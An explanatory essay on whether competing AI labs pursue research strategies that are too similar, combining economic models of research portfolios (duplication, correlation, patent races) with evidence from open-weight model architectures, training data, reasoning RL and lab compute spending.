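# Duplication and correlation of research strategies among competing AI labs

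## Research projects as gambles, and how AI labs choose them

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each decides on its own which research to fund. Several may therefore run the same experiment, stake their budgets on the same idea, or work on one problem while an equally important one gets little attention. Drug makers, aircraft builders and university scientists are in much the same position. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled this situation by studying the research portfolio, meaning all the projects under way across the firms working on a problem. They ask whether competition makes that portfolio too uniform or too varied for the good of society.

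### What a second attempt is worth

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, the economists Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) model a research project as a random draw. A firm pays a cost and receives a result of uncertain quality, where "quality" can mean how good the product is or how soon it arrives. Someone who owns two shares on the stock exchange collects the sum of their returns, but when two teams look for a cheaper way to make steel, society uses only the better method. Its gain is the larger of the two results, max{x₁, x₂}, minus the cost of both projects. Finding the same thing a second time adds nothing, if we set aside, as Dasgupta and Maskin do, the value of independently confirming a discovery.

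Having several teams work on the same problem can be worthwhile because nobody knows in advance which attempt will work. As Dasgupta and Maskin put it, "parallelism need not imply waste". Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, returns to a calculation that Richard Nelson published in 1961, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good and is otherwise poor, and the only way to find out is to build a prototype, which costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A good design then needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. Building two different prototypes at once reduces the probability that every design is poor from 0.6 to 0.36. The expected time falls to 50.8 months and the expected cost to $88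 million, even including the second prototype.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. An air force that tries up to three in turn, stopping at the first good one, expects to pay only $80.4 million but to wait 65.7 months. Parallel work therefore mainly saves time, which matters more when the finished product is more valuable. In a famous example, the atomic bomb programme, US officials in 1942 were backing five methods of producing fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they carried four into production. The perceived ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so an early bet on the favourite could easily have gone wrong.

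All this assumes that the attempts differ. Suppose two AI labs each have a 0.3 chance of solving some problem. If both follow the same path, and it works for both or for neither, the chance of at least one success is 0.30, the same as for one lab alone. If they follow independent paths, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of at least one success is 0.51. Between these cases, the chance is 0.51 − 0.21ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes (1 when they always coincide, 0 when they are independent).

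| How the two paths relate | Both succeed | At least one succeeds | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same path (ρ = 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 0.195 | 0.405 | 0.6 |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| Only one of the two can work | 0 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The last column is the same in every row, so the rows differ in value to society only because a second success adds little. The bottom row is less unusual than it looks. Dasgupta and Maskin note that basic research sometimes has a single right approach and nobody knows which it is, so one team's failure makes the other's method more likely to be right. The top row is an extreme case. Two labs on the same path still differ in skill and luck, so real pairs will usually do somewhat better than 0.30.

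Scientists working independently have often made essentially the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus, and Scheele, Priestley and Lavoisier all have a claim to oxygen. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples" and remarked that inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all been pointing them out for a century and a half (Merton 1963). Dasgupta and Maskin explain that much of the knowledge research starts from is public, and so are many of the promising approaches.

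A multiple is weak evidence that researchers are too much alike, because independent researchers also produce multiples. In the example above, two independent labs both succeed 9 percent of the time, which is about 18 percent of the occasions on which anyone succeeds. Scherer gets a similar effect from a simulated dartboard with 100 cells, each holding a different payoff, a few of them enormous. A second dart in the same cell adds nothing, but successes in different cells add up. (Dasgupta and Maskin don't let them add up, but Scherer does because customers differ and a second product may suit people whom the first does not.) Even when every throw lands at random, about 36 of 100 darts hit a cell that another dart has already hit. If the throwers favour the same part of the board, repeats become more frequent and the average payoff falls. The historical record is also biased in the other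 direction, because historians seldom record the teams that tried and failed, so a count of multiples understates how much effort went into the same problems.

### The recipe the labs share

The leading AI systems are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code. Most run on a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The transformer breaks text into small pieces and calculates, for each piece, how much weight to give the pieces around it. Chips can do much of this work at the same time, which is a major reason engineers could make transformers so big.

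Training begins with pretraining, in which engineers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, have it predict each next piece, and adjust its parameters slightly after every error. Scaling means doing this with more data, more parameters and more computing power ("compute"). As these inputs grow, the prediction error shrinks along a fairly regular curve, so companies can be more confident of a result when they spend money on scaling than when they pay researchers to come up with something new. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that companies love pretraining because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources".

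The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Recent "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 use a version called reasoning RL, in which the model gets a problem with a checkable answer, typically in mathematics or programming, and writes out a long chain of reasoning before giving a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training then makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely and those of low-scoring attempts less likely. In the simple form that Sutskever describes, the model learns nothing until it has produced a complete solution, and training then has only one score for thousands of steps. The rest of this discussion uses "the dominant recipe" to mean the combination of large transformers, pretraining on very large datasets and reinforcement learning.

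Pretraining uses nearly all the available text, so labs have little to decide about what goes in. For reinforcement learning, labs must choose which environments to build, where an environment is a set of tasks with a way to grade them. Two labs with the same recipe can therefore still make rather different choices.

### Who the labs are, and where their compute goes

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing capacity of five top developers in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and Google DeepMind could well have had more than OpenAI. Other developers include the Chinese companies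 DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, and the neolabs, which are recently founded research companies, often started by former staff of the leading labs. One neolab, SSI, had raised $3 billion when Sutskever spoke to Patel.

A lab uses its compute mainly for serving customers, for the final training run that produces a released model, and for all the work before that run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D). Anthropic leaned further towards R&D, spending about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, also by Epoch AI's estimate. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers. The company's spending is growing quickly,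 and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The final training run is the smaller part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that 9.6 percent of it went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both of which spend far less. The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, generating artificial training data, testing ideas, and models the companies never released. Engineers call some of the trial runs "derisking runs" because they test whether a change will work before the company commits to it at full size.

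Most of the research money buys information about what works, which a second lab may not need to pay for again. Denain and Wu reason that a lab some way behind the leaders should be able to skip many experiments by reading publications, hearing rumours, training on a leading model's output, or just learning that something is possible. Final runs would then take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu leave the question open because they have data on only three companies, with wide error bars. None of these figures measures how much one lab's experiments repeat another's.

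### Four things that "similar" can mean

People who complain that AI labs are all doing the same thing may have any of several complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

Duplication occurs when two or more firms do work whose result one of them already has or will soon have. Suppose a lab spends a month on derisking runs to test whether a new mixture of pretraining data helps large models, and a rival has already finished the same test. The second test costs money but is hardly a gamble, since the answer already exists.

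Correlation is the degree to which two firms' projects succeed or fail together. Sutskever believes that current models generalise far worse than people do. For example, a model can excel at programming contests and still introduce a new bug when asked to fix one. If further reasoning RL cannot correct this weakness, every lab that relies on reasoning RL will get stuck at about the same time, even if none of them repeated another's experiment.

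The variance, or riskiness, of a single project is how widely its possible results spread around their average. Dasgupta and Maskin compare a project whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5 with one whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 6. Both average 4.5, but the better of two independent projects averages about 4.67 with the narrow kind and 5.0 with the wide kind. A society that keeps only the best result therefore has some reason to prefer riskier projects. A larger pretraining run resembles the narrow project, while SSI's work on ideas about generalisation that Sutskever declined to describe is closer to the wide one.

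Crowding means that too many firms work on one problem and too few work on other worthwhile problems. Sutskever has heard that all the companies have teams producing new reinforcement learning environments, and he suspects that these teams take inspiration from the public tests they need their models to look good on. The field would be crowded if most companies built environments for the same coding tests while hardly anyone studied how a model could keep learning after its release.

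Any of these can occur without the others. The bomb programme applied five methods to one problem, so its effort was concentrated but not very correlated. A company that designs proteins and a company that writes software work on different problems, but if both depend on transformers, they share a bet. Two labs with opposite ideas about how to reach general intelligence may each write the same tool for cleaning web pages, which duplicates work but leaves their main bets independent. Long shots in different directions have high variance and no correlation.

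### Too similar compared with what?

Some similarity between labs' projects is worth accepting, because unusual approaches tend to cost more or have worse odds. To judge how much, Dasgupta and Maskin compare the projects that firms choose with those that would be best for society. In their model, two firms choose projects along a line, with conventional work in the middle and costs that rise towards the ends. The closer together the projects are, the more their results coincide. The efficient portfolio is the pair of projects that maximizes the expected value to society of the better result, minus the cost of both projects. The market portfolio is the pair that self-interested firms choose when rewards are winner-take-all, meaning that the best or first result earns the whole prize. By this standard, labs are too similar if their projects are closer together than the efficient pair, and too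 diverse if they are further apart. Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively conclude that competition makes them too similar.

To apply the test, suppose the two labs from the earlier example are both on the shared path, with a 0.30 chance that anyone succeeds. The second lab could instead take an independent path with a 0.1 chance of working, which would raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. If a solution is worth $10 billion to society, the extra 0.07 is worth $700 million. If the independent path costs $200 million more than the shared one, the lab should take it, even though its own odds fall by two thirds. A market that keeps the lab on the shared path is then too uniform. If the independent path costs $1 billion more, taking it would make the portfolio too diverse.

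Two of this benchmark's assumptions call for caution when it is applied to AI. Dasgupta and Maskin hold the number of firms fixed, so their test cannot settle whether there should be five leading labs or two. An industry can spend too much on research in total and also spread that spending over too few approaches. They also assume that a better or earlier result is always good for society, which is hardly controversial for a new way of making steel but is disputed for AI systems that may be dangerous. Someone who would prefer the next advance to come later, or only with better safeguards, will judge a different portfolio to be efficient, even when choosing from the same list of projects.

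## How alike the leading labs' research is

Outsiders can see only part of the research they would need to compare to judge how similar AI labs are. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sell access to their best models but keep most of the design details secret. The most detailed evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. In 2025 and 2026, many of the strongest open-weight models came from five Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot (whose models are called Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. OpenAI has also released some open-weight models, notably gpt-oss in August 2025.

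### Architecture

Sebastian Raschka compares published model designs in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* and finds that GPT-2, from 2019, is surprisingly similar in structure to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, from 2024 and 2025. All three are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part gathers information from elsewhere in the text, and the feed-forward part, a small neural network, then processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Between GPT-2 and the later models, developers changed how a model represents word order, reduced the memory that attention needs, and put a more efficient mathematical function into the feed-forward part. Raschka wonders whether these changes amount to more than polishing.

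Almost all big open-weight models now use a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a "router" selects a few of them for each token. GLM-5, for example, has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. This lets a company build a huge model without running all of it for every token. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten models released in January and February 2026. All eight of the large models use mixtures of experts, while the two that don't are small, with about 3 billion parameters each. The proportions are also similar across developers.

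| Model | Parameters (billions) | Active for each token (billions) | Share active | Type of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 | 5 | 4% | Full, alternating with layers that see only the last 128 tokens |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 | 10 | 4% | Full |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 744 | 40 | 5% | Sparse |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 397 | 17 | 4% | Three linear layers to one full layer |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3% | Compressed, partly sparse |
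| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2,800 | 104 | 4% | Linear, mixed with a compressed form of full attention |

The designs differ much more in their attention mechanisms. With full attention, a model compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows steeply as the text gets longer. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. The journalist Li Na compares this to taking notes on a book, which capture the gist but may not record exactly what was on page 37 (Li (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*). Sparse attention keeps the whole text but uses only selected parts of it for each token.

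MiniMax has tried linear, full and sparse attention. In late 2023, Li reports, it chose linear attention for its next main model, although the researcher who championed the idea had tested it only on models of up to 15 billion parameters. After about 3,700 trial runs, the company released a 456-billion-parameter model in January 2025, with one full-attention layer for every seven linear ones because a purely linear model had trouble finding details in long texts. Further scaling showed that this design was also weak at problems that require many linked steps. MiniMax's researchers could fix this in small experiments but couldn't tell what else might go wrong at a larger size, so their next model, M2, returned to full attention. By June 2026 the company was building for agents, which accumulate search results, code and error messages as they work through long tasks. Full attention now took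 too much computation for that, so M3 switched to sparse attention. With a million tokens of text, M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token.

Other companies have also departed from the usual designs. Most models receive explicit signals about the position of each word, but Kimi K3 does not, and Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, believes it is the first model near the frontier to do without them. Kimi K3's layers can also draw selectively on the output of much earlier layers, which adds about 4 percent to the cost of training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model split into two halves of 20 layers each. Most of a user's prompt passes through only the first half, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token to process the prompt and 16 billion to generate a response.

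Developers also quickly copy what works in each other's models. Moonshot designed Kimi K2 as a larger version of DeepSeek V3, and Z.ai used two of DeepSeek's attention methods in GLM-5. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) in turn credits OpenAI with a technique that keeps training stable, and DeepSeek trained the model mainly with Muon, an algorithm Moonshot had already used for Kimi K2. According to Li, 34 of the 45 layers in GLM-5.3-Flash use Moonshot's linear attention and the other 11 use DeepSeek-style sparse attention.

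Labs that borrow a design may still test it themselves. The AliceAI team, in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), compared Moonshot's linear attention with the kind in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, using models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The team adopted Moonshot's version after mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

Many of these developers are working on the same problem, how to process long texts with fewer computing resources, but not all in the same way. If sparse attention turned out to have a flaw, the companies using linear attention could carry on. A flaw in the transformer itself would hurt all of them, although some researchers elsewhere are working on alternatives.

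Architecture may also matter less than these comparisons suggest. Trinity Large, from the US start-up Arcee AI, handles attention differently from Z.ai's GLM-4.5, yet the two perform almost identically before fine-tuning. Raschka concludes that differences in performance probably come more from data and training methods than from architecture.

### Pretraining data

The public web is the obvious common source of training data. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents, and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, including images. When its staff noticed that their web crawler favoured text-heavy pages, they restarted it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many other developers also use.

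Developers still have to decide what to discard and how much weight to give the rest. DeepSeek's staff remove low-quality machine translations and text written by weaker AI models, on the grounds that such text mostly repeats information the model will get elsewhere. For V4.1-Flash, they used seven tokens of pure text for every token of mixed text and images, and chose not to generate large amounts of artificial image data. Choices like these could make two models noticeably different even if both developers began with the same web pages.

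Outsiders can rarely check how alike the leading labs' research is. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code, as the research institute Ai2 does with OLMo. The well-known open-weight developers seldom release both. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Moonshot published much about Kimi K3's design but did not disclose how many tokens the model was trained on, as Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* points out.

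The claim that the leading labs all train on the same data rests largely on what insiders say, because nobody outside the companies has measured the overlap. Patel asked Ilya Sutskever why models from different companies are so alike, even when their training data might not overlap. Sutskever replied that perhaps the data overlap more than people think, and that pretrained models are all "pretty much the same" for this reason (Patel). Overlap is plausible for public web pages but harder to judge for licensed, private or artificial data.

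### Post-training

Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, usually starts with fine-tuning on examples of good answers and continues with reinforcement learning. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the specialist writes several answers to the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When an answer is hard to check, a version of the model grades it against written criteria. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

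For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek-AI kept this procedure and focused on the training tasks, building automated systems that produce tasks and environments in large numbers. It states that the post-training contains "no algorithmic innovation" and that all the substantive changes are in the data.

This fits Sutskever's remark to Patel that differences between models begin to emerge in reinforcement learning, because "different people come up with different RL training". A typical technical report describes the algorithm in detail but the tasks only in general terms, so outsiders can see the similarities at this stage more easily than the differences.

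### How reasoning RL spread

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. The company described the general idea but not the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Rivals released their own reasoning models over the following months.

| Date | Reasoning models released | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | – |
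| November 2024 | Early previews from DeepSeek (R1-Lite) and Alibaba (QwQ) | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 4 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 from xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 |
| April 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 family | 7 |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | 9 |
| July 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-4.5 | 10 |

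Release dates can mislead, since a company may publish a weak model early or hold back a strong one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares performance instead. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day that a proprietary model with at least that score was publicly available. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, which is also the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

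The same method gives a wait of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. So when OpenAI introduced a new way of training and kept it secret, the wait for an open-weight equivalent was within the usual range. This comparison covers only a handful of models, and Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

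Several dates suggest that DeepSeek was already working on the same thing as OpenAI, though the four-month lag could also mean that it imitated OpenAI quickly. Its researchers published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1. R1-Lite appeared ten weeks after o1-preview, which is very little time to develop a model from nothing. DeepSeek and Moonshot then published similar methods in the same week of January 2025, too close together for either to have copied the other's paper.

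Still, independent work on a method can begin with someone else's hint. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* recounts that OpenAI's project had the internal names Q-Star and Strawberry before it became o1. The press was reporting rumours about Q-Star in November 2023, and the release of o1 then confirmed that the approach worked. Sutskever told Patel that if one company found a better way to build AI, rivals would not know how it had been done, but they would know that "something different is possible" and would try to work it out. Most likely, o1 persuaded other labs to put more money into ideas some of them already had. Labs that came later had an easier job because DeepSeek published R1's method along with its weights.

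A company can also train its model on a rival's answers, a technique called distillation. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning US policymakers that Chinese companies could do this with American models on a large scale, according to Zimubang's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026). Both companies compete with Chinese developers and stand to gain from restrictions. To the extent that such distillation happens, two models could be good at the same things even if their developers haven't done similar research.

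### Coding agents and mathematics

The companies say openly what they want their models to be good at. On the Kimi website, Moonshot presents K3 as a model for coding, knowledge work and reasoning. It also offers a coding agent, Kimi Code, as OpenAI does with Codex and Anthropic with Claude Code. Alibaba released a separate coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, in February 2026. Its larger Qwen3.5, released later that month, put more emphasis on agents that write code and run commands, which Raschka calls the main theme of the year. DeepSeek reports V4.1-Flash's results on tests of software engineering, command-line work and office automation.

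Labs work on mathematics partly because its answers can be checked, which suits reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek trains a specialist model for mathematics and keeps mathematics and code as core parts of its pretraining data.

Common tests can make the models look more alike than they are. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored nearly the same on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, but users found the newer model better. Raschka suspects the test is saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of its solvable problems. A buyer comparing two companies on such a test would see a tie and learn little about how they differ.

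Some differences are in price and audience. DeepSeek-AI designed V4.1-Flash to be fast and cheap, and admits that it trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The Indian company Sarvam concentrates on Indian languages, and Cohere's small Tiny Aya on covering many languages. But these last two are some way behind the frontier, and nearly all the leading labs want to sell a coding agent.

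### Sutskever's explanation

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever gave his account of how this came about. From about 2012 to 2020, he said, AI researchers tried many things to see what worked. After scaling laws and GPT-3 arrived, companies turned to pretraining as the low-risk investment. Scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", and everyone started to do the same thing. In his view, this left the world with "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

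Sutskever doesn't think a shortage of computing power forces companies to be alike. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, used no more than 64 chips for any experiment, roughly equal to two of today's. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed only two chips. He argues that a small company should therefore be able to show that a new idea works, even if building the best possible system takes much more computing power. Patel objected that the transformer didn't become famous immediately. It became standard as people tested it with more and more computing power, and a small lab with fifty ideas might not be able to tell which one to test this way. Sutskever agreed about the history but said his own company had enough computing power to prove its case.

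Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, looks more attractive if investors believe that the big labs have run out of ideas. It had sought funding at a valuation of $32 billion, and he says its technical approach is the main thing that distinguishes it. He also attributes some of what he says about other companies to hearsay or posts on Twitter. Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 and also left OpenAI to pursue riskier research, has made a similar complaint.

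The published designs support Sutskever on the broad recipe. They give less support to his line about companies and ideas, unless "ideas" means only those as big as pretraining. MiniMax alone has adopted three kinds of attention in three years. Sutskever expects the companies to converge again once somebody finds a better approach.

### What outsiders cannot see

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of published designs, had 102 entries by September 2026. It includes gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and the old Grok 2.5, but no Claude model and none of the current flagships from OpenAI or Google. Raschka (2026) writes in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures* that even companies that release their weights now tend to publish less detailed papers than they used to.

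This evidence could make the leading labs look more alike than they are, because most of it is about companies that publish their designs and borrow from one another's papers. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot borrow as easily from work that the other keeps secret. A released model also reveals little about research that failed or isn't finished. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Some of the rest may have gone to ideas quite unlike the dominant recipe. Sutskever told Patel that researchers do not discuss all machine learning ideas freely.

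Comparisons of the labs could also understate how similar their research is. Staff move between the closed labs and take their knowledge with them, so the labs may have converged on methods that none of them has published. Brand names can also hide similarities. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax each have their own version of sparse attention, but the three versions may be little more than one idea. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to judge, because two labs that announce different products might still be training on much the same tasks.

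## Why competing firms choose projects that are too similar

The leading AI labs may use the same approach because nobody has a better one. But economists also have a general reason to expect rival firms to choose projects that are too similar. A firm that tries something different raises the chance that somebody will succeed if the usual approach fails, and part of that benefit goes to its competitors. Dasgupta and Maskin had no settled view before they modeled the question, and they ended by remarking that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

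### Two firms on a line

In this two-firm model, projects lie on a line from 0 to 1. Firm 1 chooses a position a₁ in the upper half, and firm 2 chooses a₂ in the lower half. The cost C(a) is lowest at the midpoint, ½, and rises increasingly steeply towards the ends, on the assumption that an unusual strategy needs more materials and other inputs.

The firm with the better of the two results, x₁ and x₂, collects that result's full value to society, and the other firm gets nothing. R₁ and R₂ are the two firms' expected prizes. Both firms choose their projects at the same time, know each other's costs and prospects, and want the largest expected prize after costs. The market portfolio is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of projects where neither firm would gain by switching alone.

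Since the winner collects everything that society gains, the two expected prizes add up to the expected value of the better result:

R₁ + R₂ = E[max{x₁, x₂}]

Here E means the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose firm 1 moves a little further from the middle. Society's net gain changes by the change in R₁ plus the change in R₂, minus the extra cost. Firm 1 counts the change in R₁ and the extra cost but ignores the change in R₂, so the social and private gains differ by the move's effect on the rival's expected prize.

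This gives Proposition 1. If moving further apart from the market equilibrium would raise the rival's expected prize, the market's projects are too close together. If it would lower the rival's prize, they are too far apart. (Dasgupta and Maskin choose cost curves that give each problem a single best answer. Without them, the result only identifies which small changes would help.)

### Why distance helps the rival

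In Proposition 2, Dasgupta and Maskin show that the market portfolio is too correlated under two assumptions. The first is that as two projects move closer together, equal results become more likely, and this effect weakens steadily as the results differ more. The second is that good and bad luck are symmetric, so two results near the top of the range are as likely as two results equally near the bottom.

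Suppose each project is equally likely to produce a result worth $4 billion or $10 billion, and that luck decides who wins a tie. If both firms follow the same path and always get equal results, the better result is worth $7 billion on average, and each firm expects $3.5 billion. If firm 1 switches to an independent path, the chance that at least one result is worth $10 billion rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The better result is then worth $8.5 billion on average, and each firm expects $4.25 billion.

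Society gains $1.5 billion from the switch, but firm 1 gains only half of that. The other half goes to firm 2, which now wins outright whenever it gets the good result and firm 1 gets the bad one. If the independent path costs $1 billion more, firm 1 won't switch, even though society would gain $0.5 billion on net if it did.

If one of two AI labs that both rely on reasoning RL moved most of its researchers to a different method, there would be more cases where only that lab succeeded and more where only its rival did. The lab's investors would count only the first kind as a benefit.

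### When research either succeeds or fails

Under Proposition 3, the market's projects are again too correlated when research simply succeeds or fails, even if firms are not risk neutral and the winner does not collect the full social value. All projects now cost the same, but unusual ones are less likely to succeed. The chance of success, p(a), is highest at the midpoint, stays below ½ everywhere, and falls at an increasing rate towards the ends. The correlation between the two projects' outcomes is 1 − (a₁ − a₂), so two projects at the midpoint always succeed or fail together, and projects at opposite ends are independent. A firm gets nothing if it fails, 1 if both firms succeed, and U, which is greater than 1, if it succeeds alone.

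Bulut and Moschini (2005), in *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments*, give a short proof. Firm 1 gets 1 whenever it succeeds and a further U − 1 if it succeeds alone, so it maximizes

p(a₁) + (U − 1) × P(only firm 1 succeeds).

Society wants at least one firm to succeed. The probability of that is p(a₂), firm 2's chance of success, plus the probability that only firm 1 succeeds. Firm 1 cannot affect p(a₂), so it would serve society best by maximizing its chance of succeeding alone. But firm 1 also wants to succeed when its rival does, so it chooses a project closer to the midpoint, where its own chance of success is highest.

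To see how large the bias can be, let p(a) = 0.4 − 0.8(a − ½)². A project at the midpoint then has a 0.4 chance of success and a project at either end has 0.2. If the firms are equally far from the midpoint and d is the distance between them, each has a chance p = 0.4 − 0.2d², and the chance of at least one success is (1 + d)p − dp². This is highest when d is about 0.50, which makes the correlation about 0.50 as well. In the market, by contrast, neither firm wants to move once

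p − p² = 0.4d × [(U + 1)/(U − 1) + d(1 − 2p)].

The condition for the efficient pair is the same, except that 1 replaces (U + 1)/(U − 1). Because this fraction is always greater than 1, competing firms choose projects that are too close together, but the fraction approaches 1 as U grows.

| Reward for succeeding alone (U) | Correlation | Each firm's chance | Both succeed | At least one succeeds |
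|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.426 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.373 | 0.287 | 0.459 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.462 |
| Efficient pair | 0.50 | 0.351 | 0.238 | 0.464 |

When U is 2, each firm is more likely to succeed than it would be in the efficient pair, but the chance that at least one succeeds is lower. Although the correlation is far from the efficient level, that chance falls by only 2.5 percentage points, a loss of $250 million if a solution is worth $10 billion. The loss depends on the curve for p(a), so the example shows the direction of the bias better than its size.

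Even the efficient pair produces two successes in about half the cases where at least one firm succeeds. Firms can also be too far apart. At opposite ends of the line, they would have only a 0.36 chance of at least one success, compared with 0.40 if both stayed at the midpoint.

### Shared markets, secrets and copying

The bias in this example depends on how much better it is to succeed alone than to succeed together. In a strict patent race, two firms that make the same discovery each have an even chance of getting the patent, so each expects half the prize and U is 2. If two successful firms would instead cut prices until neither made much profit, U would be much higher, and both would have a strong reason to choose different projects. If both could earn well, perhaps because their customers want different things, U could be below 2. Dasgupta and Maskin exclude this last case by assuming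 that a monopolist earns at least as much as two competitors together, but the example still has an equilibrium in that case. Research may therefore be less diverse in a market where several labs can earn well than in a strict race.

Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, finds a similar result in a model where many firms can each pursue several projects. Fiercer competition, defined as any change that lowers firms' profits, leads the firms to develop a wider variety of projects and duplicate one another less.

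Bulut and Moschini study firms that can keep a discovery secret instead of patenting it. A firm that succeeds alone can choose whichever protection is more profitable. If both firms succeed, each may rush to patent before the other shuts it out, even when secrecy would have been more profitable. The option of secrecy therefore raises the reward for succeeding alone and can leave the reward for succeeding together unchanged. In their numerical example, the efficient correlation is 0.48 and the market correlation with patents alone is 0.76. Adding the option of secrecy lowers the market correlation to 0.63 at best, when secrets never leak.

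Closed AI labs rely heavily on secrecy, and a lab that makes the same discovery as a rival can usually use it. Their situation is closer to one without patents, for which Bulut and Moschini calculate a correlation of 0.73. The improvement over patents alone is small, and it comes only from the assumption that two firms with the same secret compete away some of their profit.

Copying a rival's discovery has a different effect from sharing a market with the rival. In the example with U = 2, suppose a firm that fails can copy its rival's success and take 0.5 of the 2 that the rival would have earned. The market correlation then falls from 0.80 to 0.71. If the sole winner's reward drops to 1.5 and the other firm gets nothing, the correlation instead rises to 0.88. A firm that can copy gains when its rival succeeds where it failed, so it takes some account of the benefit it would otherwise ignore.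 In the extreme case, where both firms earn the same whenever either succeeds, each wants what is best for society, though each would prefer that the other bear any extra cost of choosing an unusual project.

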